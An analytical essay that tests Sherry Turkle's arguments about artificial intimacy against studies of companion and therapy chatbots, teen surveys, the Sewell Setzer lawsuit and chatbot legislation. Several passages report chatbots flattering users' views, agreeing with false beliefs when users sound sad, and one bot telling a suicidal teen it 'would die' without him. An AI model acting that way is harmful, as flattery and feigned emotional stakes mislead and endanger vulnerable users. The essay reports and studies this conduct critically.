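Chatbots relieve loneliness in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after a single session with an AI companion. It fell about as much as it did for people who talked to another person, whereas watching YouTube videos didn't help. In a further study, people talked to the companion every day for a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness. Feeling heard mattered most. These results support the early part of Turkle's sequence, in which the chatbot is better than being alone, but a week is too short to test the rest.

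Trials lasting several weeks have found much less benefit. The largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" and randomly assigned people to a version. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People found a moderately relationship-seeking model the most appealing and went on wanting to use it, but a month of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

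That is fairly close to what Turkle would expect, since users kept wanting something that wasn't helping them, but it isn't the decline she predicts. A smaller trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) also found little change. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

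*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?* (2026) bears on Turkle's claim that people settle for too little. In this two-week experiment with new university students, texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, while texting a supportive chatbot did no better than keeping a short journal. Turkle blames texting for starting the problem, yet the students who benefited were texting. Having a person at the other end seems to matter more than being able to see them.

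### Whether use causes loneliness

The trial most often cited in support of Turkle is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments had small, inconsistent effects. Personal conversations, for example, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did. On average, participants finished the month a little less lonely and socialising a little less, but every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change.

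The result that made the news was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether long conversations crowd out friends, as Turkle says, or whether people talk to ChatGPT for longer when they have nobody to see. Both could easily be true.

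In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a trial published in November 2026, 306 people gave up AI for two weeks while 319 carried on as usual. Loneliness fell more among those who stopped (β = −0.099, p = 0.028), and they spent more time with other people. The effect is small and the statistical evidence for it is modest, but because the researchers decided who stopped, how lonely people were beforehand can't explain it.

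This is the best causal evidence for Turkle's view that AI takes the place of human company, though it isn't specifically about artificial intimacy. The participants gave up AI of every kind, and many had used it mainly for work or entertainment. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to word an awkward email may ask a colleague instead and end up having lunch with them. If that is what happened, AI displaces human company more widely than Turkle describes, and pretend empathy has less to do with it.

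Evidence about companion chatbots themselves is mixed and weaker on cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, which is the order Turkle proposes. But people whose friendships are already failing may be more likely to keep using a companion. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Nine in ten counted as lonely, and about three times as many said Replika had encouraged their contact with people as said it had replaced that contact. These were the students' own judgments, and the survey left out people who had quickly given up on Replika.

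The start of Turkle's sequence also doesn't fit some users. Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who wrote an essay with her in 2024, told KQED about his team's analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. There were nearly 60 per cent more posts about relationships that began by accident than about ones that people had sought. Typically the person wanted help with a draft and the conversation became flirtatious. These people weren't fleeing vulnerability, at least at first, so a warning about doing so probably wouldn't have seemed relevant to them.

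### Whether anyone has measured the skills

Turkle's central prediction is that people who rely on chatbots get worse at empathy, listening and compromise. The trials above measured loneliness, time with other people and dependence on the chatbot. None of them tested whether participants got worse at these skills, which can stay the same even when a person sees fewer friends.

Turkle made a similar argument about phones in *Reclaiming Conversation*, citing research by Sara Konrath and colleagues that found a drop of about 40 per cent in American students' self-reported empathy since the late 1970s. Konrath and colleagues later extended the data to 2018, in *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* (2023), and found that empathy had been rising since about 2008, the period when smartphones and texting took over. Questionnaires only measure how empathic people believe they are,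 and phones may have done harm that something else outweighed. Still, the newer evidence of the kind Turkle cited doesn't support her earlier forecast of deskilling.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, comes closest to testing Turkle's account with chatbots. People discussed conflicts with others, including real ones from their own lives, with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI agreed with them became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. This is good evidence for Turkle's claim that affirmation makes people less likely to compromise. However, the study measured people's intentions after brief exchanges, so it doesn't show that they became less able to apologise.

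Turkle told *Wired*, in the interview excerpted by MIT News, that it is a "myth" that chatbots are practice for talking to people, as designers and users often claim. She argues that for someone in "the warm soup of total acceptance", the chatbot becomes the end goal. She may well be right about companion apps. But Lynn Koegel and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Noora, which has autistic people respond to remarks and tells them how to make their responses more empathetic. In a four-week randomised trial with 30 adolescents and adults, those who used Noora gave more empathetic replies to real people afterwards. Because Noora corrects its users, it supplies some of the friction that Turkle thinks people need. Whether a chatbot builds or erodes a skill may depend mostly on whether it ever tells users they got something wrong.

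To test deskilling properly, researchers would need to recruit people who hardly use companion chatbots, give half of them one for a year, and measure before and after how well everyone could follow what a stranger was feeling or settle a disagreement. No one has done a study like this, so her prediction is plausible but untested.

### What her interviews can establish

Turkle's evidence is mainly interviews, including hundreds on generative AI, according to WFDD. She learned from them that people compare their spouses with software, which no loneliness questionnaire would have picked up. The interviews also give researchers something specific to test. But, like her earlier fieldwork, they can't show how common a reaction is, or what the husband with the AI girlfriend would have done without one.

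How people are recruited for interviews also matters. In June 2025 Turkle posted a public call that began "Are you talking to technology?" and asked especially for lawyers, doctors, IT workers and parents. People who reply to such a call have something to say about the subject, and some will know Turkle's views on it. Selection can also work in the other direction. Pataranutaporn pointed out that contented users stay in a forum about AI partners, while disappointed users delete the app and leave.

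Reviewers have mostly admired the book. In the *Financial Times*, Becky Hogge said that Turkle "grounds her analysis in academic literature" and illuminates it with "often haunting vignettes". That is fair, but the studies support the stories rather well on flattery, weakly on loneliness and hardly at all on lost skills. Jennifer Szalai, whose review in *The New York Times* is summarised by MIT News, quotes Turkle as explaining that people find chatbots relaxing because "the real slips away". An earlier book, *Reclaiming Conversation*, drew harder criticism. In a 2016 review for The New Inquiry, Nathan Jurgenson objected that Turkle treats contact through a screen as a lesser kind of human contact from the start. The experiment in which students texted one another gives his objection some support.

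### From lost friction to weaker democracy

Turkle also extends the argument from friendship to politics. In her December 2023 keynote, according to the Harvard Gazette, she said that democracy depends on embracing friction, because citizens have to slow down and hear out people they disagree with. She argued that social media companies had already weakened this habit by making users angry and keeping them "with their own kind" to hold their attention. People who talk to a chatbot that never disagrees get even less practice at hearing out other views.

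Turkle describes different harms from social media and chatbots. Angry social media users may act unwisely, but they still post, vote and march. In the closing pages of *Artificial Intimacy*, she warns of "passivity and post-truth", with chatbots distracting and pacifying people who ought to be more engaged. Szalai wrote that this "rings terribly true", in an extract that Turkle reproduces on her website. It might be true, but the companion trials didn't measure voting, tolerance or willingness to listen to an opponent, and the argument can extend to politics only if deskilling in private life is real.

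A chatbot also doesn't have to agree with its user. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory argued about it with a language model that the researchers had told to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A companion app could argue with its users in the same way, but a company that earns money by keeping them talking has little reason to let it.

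## What she says about children and people in crisis, and what she would do

Turkle worries more about children than adults, because children may never learn to be patient with their friends. Adults who lose that patience after a year of talking to a chatbot once had it, and could presumably learn it again. She told Hayes that children are "really most at risk", and in her book she calls the present moment "a state of emergency".

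Her reasoning comes from psychoanalysis. She says children create an inner life by "bringing the people around them inside them", as quoted in MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*, a summary of a *Boston Globe* newsletter from October 2026. For example, a girl whose father calms her after nightmares gradually learns to calm herself as he would. With a chatbot, Turkle says, "there is nothing to bring inside".

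In the book, Turkle calls the chatbot an "ideal self-object". The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut used "self-object" for someone a child relies on to feel steady and valued, almost as if that person were part of the child. Kohut thought that children grow through those people's small, bearable failures. For example, when a father is slow to come, his daughter has to manage alone for a few minutes and learns that he gets tired. A chatbot responds at once and never tires. Turkle predicts that children who grow up with a chatbot "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity".

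The theory is coherent but hard to test, and a girl who uses a chatbot usually still has her father. Turkle says teachers have told her that some pupils already struggle to imagine how another child feels. But teachers told her much the same for *Reclaiming Conversation*, years before ChatGPT. She blamed phones then, so the teachers' accounts can't show how much chatbots have added to the problem.

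### The boy in Chicago, and the doll

The book describes an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses one phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT. In Turkle's account, he sees them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. With ChatGPT he doesn't have to be patient or regret what he blurts out. If he is rude to his grandmother, she may go quiet, and he can find out that he hurt her. Turkle writes that chatbots instead follow the rule "If presented with a negative affect, neutralize it."

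His grandparents were already just voices on the phone, though, and they can still visit or send a birthday present. He may also understand how they differ from ChatGPT better than he can explain it. The story would be stronger evidence if he had started treating his grandmother like ChatGPT, for instance by hanging up when she bored him.

Turkle's other main example is toys. A child with a baby doll has to invent what the doll wants and why it is crying, whereas a child who says something nice to Ropet, a furry digital pet, gets instant affection back. Turkle thinks that the toy's responses leave the child little to imagine and that "the space for self-reflection closes down".

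Early tests partly support her. Spichak (2026) reports on research by Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge in which AI toys handled pretend play poorly. When a child said it was time for the toy to go to sleep, the toy replied that it didn't sleep. With a doll, the child could have kept pretending. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

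That last reply is awkward for anyone trying to design a better toy. "I love you too" would be the pretence that Turkle objects to, while the honest answer is cold and would probably baffle a five-year-old. It may be simpler not to sell such toys for children that young. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses media for families, tested three AI toys and advised against them for children of five and under, and advised caution up to age 12. But there is little evidence about how the toys affect children. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) call data on such relationships scarce, although the toys are already in bedrooms and daycare centres.

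Turkle also applies the idea of deskilling to schoolwork. MIT News' *Social media came for our attention. Now AI comes for our attachment* quotes her as saying that children whose chatbot writes for them "learn to prompt" rather than to think. That may be a serious problem, but it has little to do with intimacy, because a chatbot with no personality could write the same essay.

### How many teenagers use companions

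The description of Turkle's book on MIT's site says that, as of 2025, "over 70% of teens" rely on AI for companionship and emotional support. That is close to a figure in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey Common Sense Media published that year, but the survey measured use rather than reliance. Of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, about half used one at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent used one daily. The survey's definition included general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions.

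Only a third of the teenagers had used companions for social purposes, such as friendship, romance, emotional support or practising conversation. Many of the others were curious or wanted entertainment. Most users still spent more time with friends than with companions. But two findings support Turkle's argument better than the 72 per cent figure does. About a third of users found talking to companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and a third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person.

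The figures are lower when the question is only about emotional support or mental health advice. In a Pew Research Center survey from the autumn of 2025, 12 per cent of American teenagers said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, which would be about three million teenagers nationally. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 per cent had sought mental health advice from generative AI. Nine in ten of that group found it helpful.

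These surveys can't show whether companions harm teenagers or attract those who are already struggling. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The study covered all kinds of AI over a fairly short period, so it doesn't rule out the slow damage Turkle expects. But it suggests that heavy use is often a sign of problems with other causes.

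### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking on Character.AI to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. ISPR's *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024) reprints part of a *New York Times* report in which Kevin Roose calls the chatbot Setzer's closest friend. On his last day, Setzer wrote to the chatbot that he missed it, and it replied that it missed him too.

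According to Roose, Sewell had lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing *Fortnite* with friends, and spent hours at night talking to the chatbot in his room. When he told it that he thought about suicide, it urged him not to hurt himself and added, "I would die if I lost you." That reply is a clear example of pretend empathy because it implied that the chatbot had something at stake, which it did not if Turkle is right.

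His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not publish, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

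Turkle and Pat Pataranutaporn's *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Daniel announced on 8 November 2024, is about this case. Its headline states that Sewell killed himself to get closer to a chatbot, but nobody can be that certain of his motive, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Turkle and Pataranutaporn also mention his ADHD and the bullying he faced at school, and say that he felt powerful and desirable in the app.

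After his death, people called for age requirements, parental approval and better handling of words that suggest self-harm. Turkle and Pataranutaporn call these "worthy conversations", but say they distract from the fact that "artificial intimacy is no substitute for human connection". A hotline message appears when a user types certain words, so it doesn't help during the months when a boy is coming to prefer a chatbot to his friends and types nothing that looks like an emergency.

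Still, a guardrail can help someone survive a crisis, and Roose reported that Character.AI's hotline messages weren't yet active when Sewell died. The attachment that worries Turkle may also weaken the guardrails. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which companion apps are designed to produce.

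### Whether the most empathetic chatbots did the most harm

In the book, Turkle writes that in one case after another the most harmful chatbots were those "optimized for empathy and engagement". Their supportive responses, she says, overlooked paranoia and mistook violent language for empowerment. A collection of cases is a poor basis for ranking chatbots by harm, because companion apps attract people in distress and reporters are more likely to write about a chatbot that played a lover than about one that gave bad advice in a flat tone.

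Experiments offer better evidence. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer, then compared them with the originals. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers in crisis to 25 chatbots and found that companion chatbots responded appropriately less often than general assistants.

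Turkle is therefore probably right that training a chatbot to sound empathetic can make it more dangerous to someone in crisis, although neither study measured harm to real users. The first study also complicates her account of the cause, because warmth alone made the models less reliable, without any company trying to hold anyone's attention. A well-meaning charity that built a kind chatbot could have the same problem.

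### What she would forbid

Turkle's published recommendations are milder than her criticism. The Harvard Gazette reported in December 2023 that she advises "drawing a hard line" on AI that promises to be a good friend, though the phrase is the reporter's. In the anniversary preface, Turkle says she has argued to engineers that chatbots should "stay in their lane". She also objects to their saying "I". In these statements she names no age limit and asks for no law. She tells readers in the preface to see themselves as "empowered consumers" and to avoid the hype.

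Most of her recommendations there concern daily life. She wants people to keep phones out of the kitchen, dining room, bedroom, car and classroom, to eat with family and friends, and to use parks, libraries and teen centres. A phone-free bedroom might have helped a boy who talked to a chatbot in his room at night. But a teenager with nobody to eat with gains little from a phone-free dining room, and teen centres cost more than a household can pay.

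Her position also has exceptions. According to a 2024 MIT News summary of an NPR interview, she thinks relationships with chatbots can be beneficial but have drawbacks. Children and Screens, an organisation that studies digital media and child development, acknowledges in its description of a September 2026 podcast with Turkle that therapy chatbots may provide short-term support. So she seems to think that nobody should build or accept a chatbot as a friend, and that whether its other uses are acceptable depends on what it replaces.

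Removing the "I" is the easiest of her proposals to test. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's replies. One version spoke warmly in the first person, and the other made clear that it wasn't human and kept to information. More of the young people preferred the warm version, and those who did reported worse relationships and more stress. But they judged the two about equally helpful. If that holds in longer use, companies could drop much of the pretence without making the advice much less helpful.

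### What the rules require

Legislators have gone further than Turkle in some ways and less far in others. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. The best-known measures differ mainly in whether they inform users or bar some of them from access.

| Measure | Status | Notices to users | Limits on access |
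|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | At the start and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | None |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | That the chatbot is artificial, where a reasonable person might think otherwise; for known minors, a reminder every three hours | None, but companies must take steps to keep sexual content from known minors |
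| GUARD Act | US Senate bill, introduced October 2025 | At the start and every 30 minutes, that the chatbot isn't human | Bars under-18s from AI companions |
| Character.AI's own policy | Since November 2025 | Standing notice that characters aren't real people | Bars under-18s from open-ended chat |

Both state laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Turkle and Pataranutaporn call these guardrails worthy but insufficient.

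Disclosure alone doesn't answer her objection, which doesn't depend on users mistaking the chatbot for a person. Sewell knew he was talking to a chatbot. According to Roose, a notice above every chat said that everything the characters said was made up. Under the California law, an app could remind a boy every three hours that it is software and then immediately tell him how much it had missed him.

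To meet her objection, a rule would have to either limit what a chatbot says about itself, for instance by forbidding it to claim love or loneliness, or keep people away from it. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, similarly argues for laws that address emotionally engaging design as well as the harm that follows. Bernstein (2026), in *From bans to recalls*, proposes treating companion chatbots as a threat to public health. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a total ban for minors.

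The GUARD Act and Character.AI's policy come closest to a hard line, but only for people under 18. Neither would affect the husband with a chatbot girlfriend, or Turkle's classmates. Both also require checking documents or estimating ages, which reduces privacy somewhat and produces some mistakes. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, saying they already failed with social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls help least when parents don't know they are needed. But a ban on companion apps may also send teenagers to general chatbots, which many of them already use for company.

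### People with nobody to talk to

The hardest objection to Turkle concerns people who have no therapist and no one to confide in. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the US government classifies as short of mental health workers, and many poorer countries have far fewer of these workers than the United States. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy, which is close to Turkle's view that a machine has no standing to offer it. If a therapy chatbot works, such a law takes help away from people who may get nothing in its place.

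The best evidence that a therapy chatbot can work is a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth. Their chatbot, Therabot, was a language model trained on therapeutic conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or go on a waiting list. Among those who used it, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average and symptoms of anxiety by 31 per cent, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

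These effects are large, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no treatment, so the trial can't separate the effect of what Therabot said from the benefit of attention and hope. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues ran a more demanding test of a different product, comparing a generative AI therapy app to digital workbooks among 540 adults. People used the app more often and for longer than the workbooks, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups.

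In an eight-week trial by Liana Spytska (2025), 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones either used a chatbot called Friend every day or saw a therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 per cent with the therapist. Turkle could fairly cite the gap, but few people see a therapist three times a week, and a woman who can't see one at all would reasonably take the smaller improvement.

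Turkle replies that the shortage is a political choice. In the interview with Laine Perfas, she complained that resources are going into data centres instead of care. She asked what the "end game" is when a person has no community resources left and can only sit alone talking to something that isn't there, which she doesn't find dignified.

The comparison with data centres is loose, because most of the money for them comes from companies and their investors, and a legislature can't simply move it to social work. New therapists also take years to train. But she has a good point about the end game, because a cheap chatbot gives a government an excuse not to hire anyone, and a stopgap can easily become permanent.

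The Therabot trial also doesn't show that a chatbot can work safely without human supervision. The researchers monitored its conversations throughout, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. A health service that wanted the same results would need to pay somebody to monitor conversations and step in when needed.
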